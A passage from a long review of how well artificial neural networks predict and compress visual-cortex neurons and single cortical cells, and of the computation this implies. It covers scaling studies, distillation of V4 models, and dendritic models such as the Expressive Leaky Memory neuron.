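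With the shared core, the model of a new mouse needed less than 30 minutes of recordings to reach a median noise-corrected correlation of 0.65, while models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than 60 minutes. On a set of shorter recordings, from a project that also mapped the wiring of the same piece of cortex, the shared core raised the median correlation from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76.

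Squaring 0.58 and 0.76 gives shares of variance of 0.34 and 0.58, both below the 0.73 that Du and colleagues report. The lower shares don't mean the network is worse, because it has to predict each neuron's activity throughout a video, while Du and colleagues' network predicts one number for each still image.

*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) has the largest dataset so far, with 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice. Its model beat the winning entries on the main tracks of two public prediction contests, raising the average correlation from 0.33 to 0.37 in one and from 0.29 to 0.33 in the other. These scores are for single trials and have no noise correction. Squaring them gives about 11 to 14 percent of total variance, close to the figure for monkey V1, although the species and recording methods differ. When the model received the activity of 256 simultaneously recorded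 neurons as well as the video, it still reached only 0.37. Even the largest models fail to predict most of a single mouse neuron's activity in a given second.

Networks that predict neurons equally well can also differ in their internal activity. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima, Beyeler and colleagues, 2026) trained eight networks on the same recordings from freely moving mice, changing only the part that processes the image. Two of them predicted the neurons almost equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. But when a simple classifier was used to read the orientation of a striped pattern from each network's internal activity, it was right 78 percent of the time for one and 61 percent for the other. Across all eight networks, the classifier did tend to be more accurate for those that predicted the neurons better. Still, an equal prediction score is weak evidence that two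 networks perform the same computation, and therefore weak evidence that either performs the mouse's.

Twins of monkey cortex cover fewer neurons. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (2026), Lad, Franke and colleagues used twins of V1 and V4 that combine the two approaches. Both start from networks trained on photographs. For V1, the team then adjusted the features to fit the recordings. For V4, they left the features fixed and fitted only the readout. They kept the 438 V1 neurons (84 percent of those recorded) and 205 V4 neurons (52 percent) that the twins predicted well.

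A neuron counted as well predicted if the model's predictions had a correlation above 0.4 with its average response. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16 percent of the variation in that average. Nearly half the V4 neurons fell short of this threshold, but the score isn't corrected for noise, so some of them may have been unreliable rather than hard to predict. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, which compares networks trained on many different visual tasks, also reports better predictions in V1 than in V4.

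Lad and colleagues used the twins to find out what each neuron prefers. They ran 1.2 million photographs through the twins, had a language model describe the 15 that excited each neuron most, and generated new images from the description. After small adjustments to position, size and angle, the best of these images drove 96 percent of V4 neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to ordinary photographs. Random images with the same adjustments did so for 9 percent. If this holds in real neurons, a short paragraph captures a good part of what excites a V4 cell. But the responses came from the twins, not from monkeys, so the test would miss any preference the twins lack.

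### Better vision networks stop making better models

The trend that Yamins and colleagues found in 2014 suggested that researchers could get better models of the visual cortex simply by waiting for engineers to build better recognition networks. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, tested whether this still works. They trained more than 600 networks of different designs and sizes on different amounts of data, then scored each one against recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and against the pattern of mistakes that primates make when recognising objects.

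The fitted curves for the two kinds of score are

neurons: S = 0.48 − 0.55 · C^(−0.16)

behaviour: S = 1 − 1.4 · C^(−0.06)

where C is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ FLOP. As C grows, the last term in each equation shrinks towards zero, so the neural score can never pass 0.48, while the behavioural score can approach 1. Going from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP takes the neural score from 0.39 to 0.42 to 0.44. The behavioural score goes from 0.30 to 0.39 to 0.47. (The limit of 0.48 is a normalised correlation averaged over four areas, so its closeness to the 48.5 percent from 2014 is a coincidence.)

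Adding training images helped more than adding parameters. When networks were trained on all the data, enlarging them led to an estimated limit of 0.44. The kind of image also mattered, as networks trained on handwritten digits gained almost nothing as models of the cortex. Scale improved predictions most for the later visual areas.

A follow-up study, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), found the same levelling off across eight datasets, which included human brain scans and scalp recordings as well as monkey neurons. Continuing to train the network on neural recordings alongside photographs still improved the scores on nearly every dataset, with no clear limit at the sizes available, and the gains carried over to other datasets. Using more recordings to fit the readout had the largest effect, and each doubling of the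 data added a roughly constant amount to the score.

Willeke and colleagues found a similar pattern in the mouse. They trained models with 1 million to 300 million parameters. Predictions of neural activity improved little beyond 80 million parameters, but kept improving with more recording sessions. In language modelling, by contrast, larger models have been a main source of progress.

The plateau is limited evidence that neural computation is compressible. If imitating cortical neurons took enormous networks, we would expect prediction to keep improving as networks got bigger, and it doesn't. But all of these networks level off well short of a perfect score, so we can't tell from them how large a network would need to be to reach one.

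The variance that models miss may also matter less than its size suggests. Yamins and colleagues measured how differently the whole IT population responded to each pair of images, then did the same for the responses their model predicted. The two patterns matched almost as closely as the noise allowed, although the model missed half the explainable variance at single sites. They concluded that much of what it missed may not be relevant to recognising objects. The behavioural curve is consistent with this, since networks' mistakes keep becoming more like those of primates after the networks' match to neurons has stopped improving. But the missed variance could still matter for the visual cortex's other functions.

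### Why the predictions fall short

One explanation is that recognition networks learn the wrong task. Animals use vision to move, judge distances and anticipate events, but training a network only to label photographs does not require it to develop features for these tasks. This would explain why the VGG-19 model stopped improving after a fifth of the images, and why further training on neural recordings helps. According to *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction as a model of the mammalian dorsal visual pathway*, a network trained to predict the next moment of its visual input matched mouse visual cortex more closely than networks built on other principles.

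However, the training objectives that engineers have tried so far make surprisingly little difference at large scale. Gokce and colleagues included networks trained on unlabelled images and others trained to match images with captions. Both kinds predicted neurons about as well as networks trained on labelled images. If the training objective is what limits prediction, the right one is probably not among those commonly used for still images.

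A shortage of recordings is the best-supported explanation for the limited accuracy of data-trained models. The three-layer network for monkey V1 needed every available image, accuracy in the mouse rose with the number of images, and the 2026 scaling studies found that adding neural data still helped after adding other resources had stopped helping. The returns are diminishing, though. Willeke and colleagues describe the gains from their larger datasets as modest, and say that 60,000 neurons from eight mice already give high accuracy. They suspect that their videos and images lack variety. If so, longer recordings with similar material would add little.

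The third candidate is recurrence. Most of these networks pass signals in one direction, from the image to the output, but the cortex also has extensive connections from later areas back to earlier ones. *Top-down perceptual inference shaping the activity of early visual cortex* (Csikor, Meszéna and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that includes such connections and learns without labels. The model reproduced a wide range of experimental results in V1 and V2, including V2's sensitivity to texture. This shows that top-down signals can account for known effects, but reproducing those effects is an easier test than predicting the response to an arbitrary photograph.

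Direct comparisons give recurrence less support. CORnet-S, a recurrent network modelled loosely on the visual areas, was ahead of other designs when Gokce and colleagues trained them on few images. With more training the others caught up, and some transformers, which have much less built-in structure, overtook it. In the monkey V1 experiments, each image lasted only 60 milliseconds, so the responses were mainly feedforward, as Cadena and colleagues note. Feedback from higher areas therefore can't be the main reason the best models still miss 44 percent of the explainable variance in those data, though it may matter more when an animal looks at a scene for longer.

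How much computation an adequate model needs depends on which of these explanations is right. If the task is wrong or the recordings are too few, better weights could close the gap in a network of the same size. Recurrence would add operations, because the network runs its layers several times for each image, but it wouldn't necessarily add parameters. None of the three explanations requires modeling ion channels or dendritic compartments. De Schutter could reply that missing biophysics would also produce a plateau, and the scores alone can't rule that out. A fair test would add dendrites to a network fitted to natural images, give a plain network the same number of extra parameters, and compare how well the two predict the same neurons.

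## How far models of visual cortex can be shrunk

Networks that predict visual cortex range in size from about 11,000 parameters, in one of Du and colleagues' minimodels, to 300 million in the largest OmniMouse model. Beyond a certain size, adding parameters barely improves predictions, so large models may have many unnecessary parameters. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) built a 60-million-parameter model of neurons in area V4 of macaque monkeys, then compressed it into a separate small model for each neuron to see how many parameters were needed. The small models have 5,000 times fewer parameters and comparable accuracy.

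That comes to about 12,000 parameters each. *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* (2026), an NPR report published by Michigan Public, gives 10,000 and quotes Cowley as saying such a model would fit in a tweet or an email. *AI, monkey brains, and the virtue of small thinking*, a press release from Cowley's institution, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, puts the reduction at about 1,000-fold, but the paper's figure is 5,000. The scores, filter counts and experimental details here come from the study's 2023 preprint, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*.

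### Building the large model

Cowley and colleagues implanted a 96-electrode array in V4 of each of three monkeys. While a monkey kept its gaze on a dot, they showed it colour images for 100 milliseconds each and counted every neuron's spikes over a window of the same length. They used 44 sessions for training, with about 50 neurons and 2,000 images in a typical session and about 78,000 different images in all. They used four other sessions, with 219 neurons in total, for testing.

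The large model starts with ResNet50, a network trained to label photographs. One of its middle layers feeds 25 smaller networks, which the team trained on the recordings, and the model averages their predictions. With limited data, each of the 25 makes different errors, and averaging cancels some of them.

Between some sessions, the team also ran 500,000 candidate photographs through the model and picked those on which the 25 networks disagreed most, since the monkey's responses to these would be the most informative. They also used "gaudy" images, made by setting each colour channel of every pixel to its maximum or minimum. Training on both kinds of image gave better predictions for ordinary photographs than training on the same number of randomly chosen ones.

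The large model had a median noise-corrected R² of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for ResNet50 with a simple readout. These scores use Pospisil and Bair's noise correction. A correction that many other V4 studies use would have added about 0.15, so a higher score in another study doesn't necessarily mean a better model.

### Distillation and pruning

Knowledge distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a large one, the teacher. Pruning then deletes the parts of the student that contribute least. For each of the 219 test neurons, Cowley and colleagues went through these steps:

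1. They fitted a readout from the large model to the neuron, then collected the model's predicted responses to 12 million photographs from Flickr.
2. They trained a student with five layers of 100 filters to reproduce those predictions.
3. They ran 5,000 photographs through the student and measured how much each filter's output varied from one photograph to the next.
4. Working back from the readout to the first layer, they deleted the filters that varied least, as long as the rest still accounted for at least 90 percent of the variance in the layer's output.
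5. They retrained the remaining network on the 12 million predictions.

Suppose four filters account for 60, 32, 6 and 2 percent of the variance in a layer's output. The rule deletes the last two, which leaves 92 percent of the variance, but keeps the second because deleting it as well would leave only 60 percent.

| Model | Parameters | Median noise-corrected R² |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 60 million | 0.60 |
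| Compact model | about 12,000 | 0.55 |
| ResNet50 with a simple readout | about 6 million | 0.45 |
| Student trained directly on the recordings | about 136,000 | 0.11 |

The layer sizes in the preprint imply that distillation reduced the number of parameters about 440-fold and pruning another 11-fold. Most of the compression therefore came from starting with a small student rather than from the pruning rule.

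The median compact model has 164 filters, compared with about 150,000 in the large model. When Cowley and colleagues pruned from the first layer forwards instead, the median was 264, so the result depends on the search method, and a better method might find a smaller model. They also suggest that building in known cortical operations, such as divisive normalisation, could shrink the models further.

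### A small model can exist and still be hard to find

The student that scored 0.11 had the same design as the one trained successfully by distillation, so its low score can't have been because it was too small to represent the neuron's responses. A student with 136,000 parameters can compute anything its pruned version can, because the extra weights can be set to zero.

The difference was in the training data. A session provides responses to about 2,000 images, and a vast number of settings of 136,000 weights will fit those responses. Most of these settings predict new images badly, but training on twelve million examples rules out nearly all of the bad ones.

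The 12 million examples were all the large model's predictions, so they contained no new measurements of the neuron. The large model had learned general visual features from the labelled photographs used to train ResNet50 and from V4 neurons in dozens of other sessions. To predict a new neuron, it needed only a new readout, which the team fitted to half of the images in that neuron's session. Distillation passed what the large model had learned to the student.

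So a researcher who trains a small network on recordings and gets a poor score hasn't shown that the neuron's computation is complicated. A model's final size is also a poor guide to the work needed to find it. Each compact model went through 12 million images twice, once before pruning and once after, for a total of more than 5 billion image presentations across 219 neurons. This was in addition to training the large model and recording from the monkeys.

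With enough images of the right kind, a small model of an early visual neuron can be found by training it directly on recordings, without a teacher. Du and colleagues trained their small V1 models this way. They had tens of thousands of training images for each mouse but only about 5,800 for the monkey data, though V1 neurons seem to need fewer layers than V4 neurons.

Distillation is becoming a common way to make up for scarce data. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes* (2025) uses a model of macaque V4 that other researchers built in a similar way, except that they finished by training the student again on the real recordings. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (Park, de Polavieja and colleagues, 2026) proposes using easily trained networks, such as transformers, to guide models that resemble the brain more closely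 but are harder to train.

### Shared filters and a dot detector

Making the models small was partly a way to understand them, because a model with hundreds of filters is hard to turn into a simple description of what one neuron detects. Abbasi-Asl and Yu's earlier *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4* (2020) had the same aim.

In nearly all of Cowley and colleagues' compact models, the first three layers keep about 50 filters each and the later layers only 5 to 10. When the team ran 10,000 photographs through pairs of models, activity in the early layers matched closely, but the final outputs had little in common. The models seem to start from a common set of simple features and differ in how they combine them, a step the team calls consolidation.

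To test this, they trained one network to predict all 219 neurons, with the same filters in the first three layers for every neuron. Ten filters per layer were enough to beat ResNet50, and accuracy began to level off at about 50. Freezing the shared filters at random values made the predictions worse, so the network needs particular filters, not just any varied set.

One compact model responds most strongly to a few small dots. None of its early filters looks like a dot, so researchers deleted filters to see which ones mattered for this preference. The model still preferred the same size of dot after they deleted 40 of the 54 filters in its third layer. Among the filters that mattered, four each respond to a different curved corner of the dot, and two respond to long edges and reduce the model's output.

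For a small dot, the outputs of the four corner filters overlap and add up to a strong response. The corners of a large dot are too far apart for the outputs to overlap, and its long edges trigger inhibition. A tiny dot produces too little activity for a strong response. The model can therefore detect dots of a certain size with ordinary filters, sums and rectifiers.

In a later session, Cowley and colleagues showed dots to a monkey and found five V4 neurons that preferred particular dot sizes, numbers and positions, as other compact models had predicted. This confirms that V4 contains dot detectors, but the neurons may not work the way the model does. The Stanford retina network also responded correctly to an omitted flash, but apparently by a different mechanism from the retina's. Cowley and colleagues suggest tracing the connections of V4 neurons and disturbing the circuit to test whether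 the neurons work like the model.

### Using the models to choose images for real neurons

A model could score well on random photographs yet make large errors on the images that matter most for a given neuron. Cowley and colleagues therefore used the compact models to choose or create images, then showed these images to two of the monkeys in later sessions. Because electrodes can shift between sessions, the researchers paired each neuron with the model that best predicted its responses to the other images shown that day.

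| Image | Average change in the neurons' response |
|---|---|
| The photograph, out of 500,000, with the highest predicted response | +137% |
| An image synthesised to give the highest predicted response | +153% |
| A photograph slightly altered to raise the response | +84% |
| A photograph slightly altered to lower the response | −33% |
| A preferred photograph, blurred where the model predicted the largest drop | −46% |
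| A preferred photograph, blurred in random places | −4% |

The first two rows are relative to random photographs, and the others to the unaltered image. The slightly altered photographs, known as adversarial images, are the most demanding test. The team changed each pixel by an average of no more than about 4 percent of its range, so the altered image looked much like the original. Most changes that small would presumably have little effect, but the team used the models to find changes that moved the real neurons' responses substantially in the intended direction.

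The models were much worse at predicting how strong a response would be. They predicted that the synthesised images would produce, on average, 112 more spikes per second than the best photographs, but in the real neurons both kinds of image produced equally strong responses. Across neurons, the R² was −26 for the synthesised images (without noise correction) and 0.2 for the best photographs. An R² of −26 means that the squared errors were 27 times as large as they would have been if the models had predicted the average response every time.

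Cowley and colleagues expected some failure here, because the procedure that creates these images can adjust every pixel to exploit the model's errors. They conclude that the compact models capture V4 neurons' preferences even for images very unlike the training images. That seems true of which images a neuron prefers, but not of how strongly it responds. A simulation that used these models in place of V4 could send badly exaggerated signals to the next area whenever it processed an unusual image.

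### Small networks elsewhere in the visual cortex

In their published abstract, Cowley and colleagues also report strong compression in V1 and in IT, at the other end of the pathway. The IT result is more surprising because IT neurons respond to complex shapes and researchers have usually modelled them with the deep layers of large networks.

Du and colleagues provide independent evidence that models of V1 can be shrunk. They started with a four-layer network and removed parts until the predictions got worse. In mice, a one-layer network predicted 61 percent of the explainable variance, a two-layer network 71 percent, and three- and four-layer networks 73 percent. In monkeys, two layers did as well as four. A network for the whole population needed about 320 feature maps in its second layer. They also built minimodels, which share a first layer but each predict a single neuron, and these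 needed an average of only 32 second-layer feature maps in mice and 7 in monkeys.

This resembles the pattern in V4, where neurons share simple early filters and then combine them in different ways. It also shows why a model of one neuron can be much smaller than a model of an area. Each V1 neuron uses only a few second-layer features, but different neurons use different ones, so the population needs many.

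*Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* compared task-trained networks of different depths and found that very deep ones predicted mouse visual cortex no better than shallow ones. Some networks with only four convolutional layers predicted it at least as well as networks with many more. The mouse's visual system has fewer stages than a primate's, so this result is weaker evidence about monkeys or people.

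Sometimes a model needs no learned filters. *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity* (Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli, 2026) compared several versions of AlexNet, an eight-layer recognition network, with a set of hand-designed filters tuned to edges of different sizes and orientations. The hand-designed filters predicted the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons substantially better than any of the trained networks did. Cadena and colleagues had found the opposite, with VGG-19 scoring six points higher than a similar set of filters. The images may explain the difference, because Cadena and colleagues used photographs and textures made from them, while the neurons in the newer comparison had seen only artificial textures and matching noise.

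Yerxa and colleagues also tested how many of a network's units it takes to predict each neuron. Researchers usually let the readout draw on thousands of units, which may let it fit a neuron that none of them resembles. When the readout could use only a few units, trained networks predicted neurons much better than untrained ones. In V1, an untrained network narrowed the gap only when the readout could combine hundreds of units. Restricting the readout is therefore a better test of whether a network has learned the right features, although it doesn't shrink the network that computes them.

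### One neuron or a whole area

The 5,000-fold reduction compares a model that can predict all 219 test neurons with a model that predicts one. Predicting all of them would take 219 compact models with about 2.6 million parameters in total, only 23 times fewer than the large model has.

Sharing the early layers recovers much of the difference. Based on the sizes in the preprint, the network with 50 shared filters per layer has about 30,000 parameters in its shared layers and another 884 for each neuron. The total is roughly 224,000, about 270 times fewer than in the large model, and the average is about 1,000 per neuron. Adding neurons would lower this average a little further, but each would still need its own readout, and a larger and more varied population might need more shared filters, as V1 does.

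These ratios all compare one artificial network with another, so they don't measure compressibility relative to biology. A team that started with a more wasteful network would get a larger ratio. The absolute size is more informative, since a few thousand parameters per neuron is small, though it doesn't measure how many operations the model needs.

### The unpredicted 45 percent

A median score of 0.55 leaves 45 percent of the explainable variance unpredicted. Compression accounts for little of this, because the large model already leaves 40 percent unpredicted. The large and compressed models also do well and badly on the same neurons, with a correlation of 0.96 between their scores.

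A student model trained only on its teacher's predictions has almost no chance of learning what the teacher missed. Cowley and colleagues therefore compressed only the part of V4's responses that a network could already predict. The other 45 percent might be equally simple, or it might take a much larger model to capture even part of it.

A shortage of data probably explains some of the large model's limits, since its accuracy rose as the team added recording sessions. It is also the best-supported explanation for the limits of other data-trained models. Feedback or dendrites could still account for the rest of the large model's limits.

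The large model's advantage over ResNet50 also depended on which laboratory had recorded the neurons. On V4 recordings from another laboratory, it scored 0.62 and ResNet50 scored 0.60. On the team's own recordings, which used the same images, the scores were 0.61 and 0.43. Cowley and colleagues attributed most of the difference between the two sets of recordings to the other laboratory's stricter criteria for keeping neurons. The large model still generalised, but training it on one laboratory's neurons gave it little advantage on another's. A compact model distilled from it may therefore be no more accurate than ResNet50 on new neurons, though it would still be hundreds of times smaller.

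The scores also cover only a neuron's average spike count in the 100 milliseconds after a still image reaches V4. Cowley and colleagues say their models leave out factors such as attention, arousal, adaptation, learning and the planning of eye movements. Pecchia reports in *Small Models, Big Insights into Vision*, a Carnegie Mellon University news release, that the team is now extending the models to video. That will test whether models of V4 neurons are still so easy to compress when the neurons' responses depend on what the animal saw a moment earlier.

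## Whether one cortical neuron needs a deep network to imitate it

Nobody knows whether the unpredicted 45 percent in V4 is complicated, partly because the recorded neurons received signals that experimenters didn't measure. With a simulated neuron, the experimenter chooses every input spike, can read every output, and can generate as much data as training requires, with no trial-to-trial noise to correct for. The detailed simulation is also the natural reference for compressibility, so a small network that reproduces its output gives the compression ratio directly. The test can't show whether the simulation is faithful to real neurons, and Druckmann doubts that it is.

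### Seven layers for one cell

*Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) used an existing model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from rat cortex. The model has 639 compartments, with 12 types of ion channel in the dendrites. It received random spikes, at rates that rose and fell, through 1,278 inputs spread over the whole dendritic tree, half excitatory and half inhibitory. The modeled cell fired about once a second on average.

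They then trained networks to predict, for every millisecond, whether the cell would spike and what the voltage in its cell body would be. For comparison, they first tried this on an integrate-and-fire neuron, and a network with a single hidden unit was enough. The layer 5 cell needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each, which predicted 94.6 percent of the variance in the voltage and scored 0.9911 on spikes. According to ELSC (2021), the brain research centre at the Hebrew University where the team works, the version published in 2021 needed five to eight layers.

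The spike score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network gives a higher spike rating to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A score of 0.9911 is less impressive than it looks because only about one millisecond in a thousand contains a spike, so on average about 9 of the 999 silent milliseconds in each second get a higher rating than the one with the spike. Many of these may be right next to the spike, which would be a harmless error.

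### What the NMDA receptors do

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. In this model, an excitatory synapse opens two types of receptor channel in the receiving cell, AMPA and NMDA. AMPA channels close within a few milliseconds, and their opening doesn't depend on the voltage. NMDA channels stay active for tens of milliseconds and pass much more current when the surrounding membrane is already depolarised, so the effect of one synapse depends on recent activity at neighbouring synapses. If enough of them are active together, the current raises the voltage, which lets in more current, and the dendritic branch can produce a spike of its own.

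When the cell had NMDA channels, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units scored 0.9769. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the channels and increased the input to keep the cell firing about once a second, a network of the same kind scored 0.9913 and predicted 95 percent of the voltage variance.

A one-layer network could imitate the cell once its NMDA channels were removed, which is good evidence that NMDA currents make the cell harder to imitate. But the network shrank less than the drop from seven layers to one suggests. The one-layer network that failed on the intact cell used 43 milliseconds of input, so its hidden layer had 1,278 × 43 × 128 weights, or about 7 million. The seven-layer network had about 9 million. If the successful one-layer network used the same window, removing the NMDA channels cut the number of weights by only about a quarter. Without NMDA currents, inputs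 to the tuft of dendrites farthest from the cell body also hardly affected the output, so their weights in the simpler network were almost zero.

A single dendritic branch is easy to imitate, even with NMDA channels. A network with four hidden units was enough for one branch with nine synapses, taken from a model of a mouse visual cortex cell. The network also predicted how the response changed with the order in which the synapses fired, although it had trained only on random patterns.

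### The imitation needs as much arithmetic as the original

Carlsmith estimated that the seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to imitate one cell. For each simulated millisecond, the first layer does 5.7 million multiplications (1,278 × 35 × 128) and the other six layers do 3.4 million in total, with an addition for each multiplication.

The simulation probably needs less computation than the network. At the Hodgkin–Huxley rate of 1.2 million FLOP/s per compartment, its 639 compartments need about 770 million FLOP/s, 1/24 of what the network needs. That rate assumes two gated channel types and steps of 0.1 milliseconds. With 12 channel types and steps of 0.025 milliseconds, the simulation might need 24 times as much, about the same as the network.

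Measured in FLOP, the network doesn't compress the neuron. It still ran several orders of magnitude faster than the simulation, probably because graphics processors handle large filters more efficiently than many small coupled equations.

Carlsmith considered the result suggestive but not strong evidence that the brain needs a lot of computation, partly because a more thorough search might find a smaller network. Beniaguev and colleagues had already called the network's size an upper bound and released their data so that others could look for a smaller one.

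### Replacing layers with memory

The search succeeded within three years. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) suspected that the seven-layer network was large because it keeps no record of its past state. It therefore has to reprocess a long window of earlier spikes at every millisecond, whereas a real neuron's voltages and ion concentrations retain information about its past.

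Their Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron has a handful of memory units, each of which fades at its own rate. In the notation of *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026), which uses a version of the model, the memory m changes at each step according to

m(t) = λ·m(t−1) + (1 − λ)·f(s(t), m(t−1)),  with λ = e^(−Δt/τ)

Here s is the synaptic input, Δt is the length of the time step, and τ is the time the memory takes to fade. With a τ of 25 milliseconds, a memory unit keeps 96 percent of its value from one millisecond to the next. The function f is a small network, with one hidden layer in the 2023 model, that combines the new input with everything in memory. A variant called the Branch-ELM first sums neighbouring inputs into 45 branch totals, then passes those totals to f instead of the individual inputs.

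Spieler and colleagues fitted these models to Beniaguev's data. The last column of the table converts each AUC in the same way as before.

| Model | Parameters | Spike AUC | Silent milliseconds per second rated above a spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.9117 | 88 |
| ELM with one memory unit and a linear f | 1,286 | 0.9255 | 74 |
| Branch-ELM with 15 memory units | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 8 |
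| Seven-layer network | about 10 million | 0.9911 | 9 |

The Branch-ELM matches the seven-layer network with almost 2,000 times fewer parameters. Most of that reduction comes from giving the model memory, since an LSTM needed only 266,000 parameters to reach the same standard, and the ELM without branches needed 53,000.

The Branch-ELM also needs less computation than the simulation. If we allow four operations for each of its 2,925 synaptic connections and two for each weight in f, it uses about 16,000 FLOP per millisecond, or 16 million FLOP/s. The low and high estimates for the simulation are about 50 and 1,000 times that, so compressibility in FLOP is somewhere between 50 and 1,000 for this cell, at this accuracy and with random input. The range is wide because nobody seems to have counted the simulation's operations directly.

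Imitating a cortical neuron doesn't require a deep network, but it takes more than a point-neuron model. The integrate-and-fire model predicted poorly. Spieler and colleagues found that accurate predictions took 10 to 20 memory units, while most simple neuron models have one or two changing quantities. Removing the hidden layer from f also made the predictions much worse.

Adding up the inputs within each branch did little harm, as long as the model grouped inputs that were neighbours on the real dendrite. This suggests that a branch's total input matters much more than which of its synapses produced it. The result is compatible with the importance of NMDA currents, which depend on interactions between neighbours, because f can still respond nonlinearly to each branch's total.

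Imitating a human neuron may take a larger model than imitating a rat neuron. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review, compares simulated cells from layers 2 and 3 of human and rat cortex. It reports that networks 128 units wide imitated the human cell less accurately than the rat cell at every network depth, and attributes this to the human cell's larger, more complex dendrites and steeper NMDA effect.

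### When one curve is enough

Simpler descriptions of pyramidal cells predate all of these networks. Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, approximated a detailed model of a cell from CA1, part of the hippocampus. Their two-layer network treats each of the cell's several dozen thin end branches as a unit that sums its inputs and applies an S-shaped curve, then combines the units' outputs. This is close to the subunit model of the retina, with dendritic branches in place of bipolar cells. According to Carlsmith, the two-layer network explained 94 percent of the variance, compared with 82 percent for a single layer. Its target was easier than Beniaguev's because it had to predict only the cell's firing rate, not the timing of each spike.

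Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018), in *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, found that predicting a neuron's voltage may not take even two layers. They adjusted the input to a detailed model of a mouse visual cortex cell until its dendrites behaved like those recorded in living mice, including long NMDA-driven depolarisations. They then disabled the model cell's output spikes and predicted the voltage in its cell body. A model that added up all the inputs and applied a single curve to the total explained about 90 percent of the variance. A model with 23 separate subunits in six layers explained only 91.5 percent.

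The NMDA channels still mattered in this cell, mostly by making each excitatory input's effect larger and longer-lasting, which a linear filter can absorb. When Ujfalussy and colleagues ran a standard laboratory test, activating up to 40 neighbouring synapses in quick succession, changing the share of NMDA current switched the cell from adding inputs less than proportionally to more than proportionally. Under lifelike input, the same change made almost no difference to the pattern of the response. This partly answers Druckmann's worry about scattered inputs, because the lifelike input included clusters of synapses that were active together.

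But a model can predict nearly all the variance in a cell's voltage and still get its spikes wrong. Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023), in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, fitted a two-layer model to a simulated CA1 cell and explained 96 percent of the voltage variance, about as much as a deep network. Both models missed the small bumps that sodium spikes in the dendrites produce in the voltage of the cell body. These bumps strongly influence exactly when the cell fires, but they are so small that missing them barely lowers the explained variance.

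AUC doesn't solve the problem. Kim and colleagues predicted the cell's output spikes from its voltage with and without the bumps. AUC did not distinguish the two cases, although the predictions with the bumps were clearly better by other measures. The scores for the layer 5 cell could have a similar flaw. So De Schutter's warning about average scores is justified here, even though the input is lifelike and the target is fully known.

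Kim and colleagues' fairly simple remedy was to predict the bumps separately, using subunits with internal memory, roughly one for each cluster of synapses. As with the ELM, adding memory improved the model without adding layers. The subunits were more than twice as accurate as ones without memory, but still explained less than 70 percent of the variance in the bumps. The combined model, which added their predictions to a simple model of the remaining voltage, predicted output spikes slightly better than a deep network did.

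All these targets are simulations. The closest thing to a test on real cells is a 2014 experiment that Carlsmith lists. Richard Naud and colleagues injected noisy current into the body and the far dendrite of layer 5 cells in a dish. A model with two compartments, much like Meister's two point neurons, predicted spike timing with 72 percent of the accuracy that the cells' own reliability allowed. But injected current bypasses the synapses, so the test leaves out most of what NMDA receptors do.

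### Why a tree limits the cost

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a general reason why dendrites shouldn't add much computation. Many dendritic effects amount to applying a nonlinear function to the sum of some of the cell's inputs. Dendrites branch like a tree, so signals can only merge on their way to the cell body, and there can't be more merge points than inputs. This limits the number of nonlinear functions a model has to calculate.

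Carlsmith works through an example with 1,000 inputs, allowing 1 FLOP for an addition and 10 for a curve:

- A point neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one curve, which takes 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP.
- A neuron with 10 branches adds up 100 inputs and applies a curve on each branch, which takes 10 × (100 + 10) = 1,100 FLOP. Combining the branches and applying a final curve takes another 20, for a total of 1,120.

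Ten branches therefore add 11 percent to the computation. Each further branch adds 11 FLOP, so even one curve per input would add about 11 times the point neuron's computation. Several of Carlsmith's experts found this kind of argument plausible, though Druckmann was sceptical. The Branch-ELM is consistent with the argument, since it needs only about four times as many parameters as the integrate-and-fire model.

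The weak point is the assumption that the point neuron processes all 1,000 inputs at every time step. A more efficient program processes a synapse only when a spike arrives there. If each input fires once a second, one spike arrives per millisecond on average, so the point neuron needs about 11 FLOP per millisecond, 1 for the input and 10 for the curve. Suppose the cell has 100 branches and the program must update all of them every millisecond, at 11 FLOP each. The whole cell then needs 1,100 FLOP per millisecond, about 100 times as much computation as the point neuron.

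The program might avoid this by skipping quiet branches. With ten inputs per branch, a spike arrives on a given branch only about every 100 milliseconds. But NMDA currents last tens of milliseconds, and the branches can affect one another through spikes travelling back from the cell body, so it isn't clear how often a program could skip an update without losing accuracy. The argument also depends on each curve taking little computation to calculate. It gives a reason to expect a modest amount of computation per time step, but doesn't limit how many time steps the model needs.

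### Hard to predict, or able to compute?

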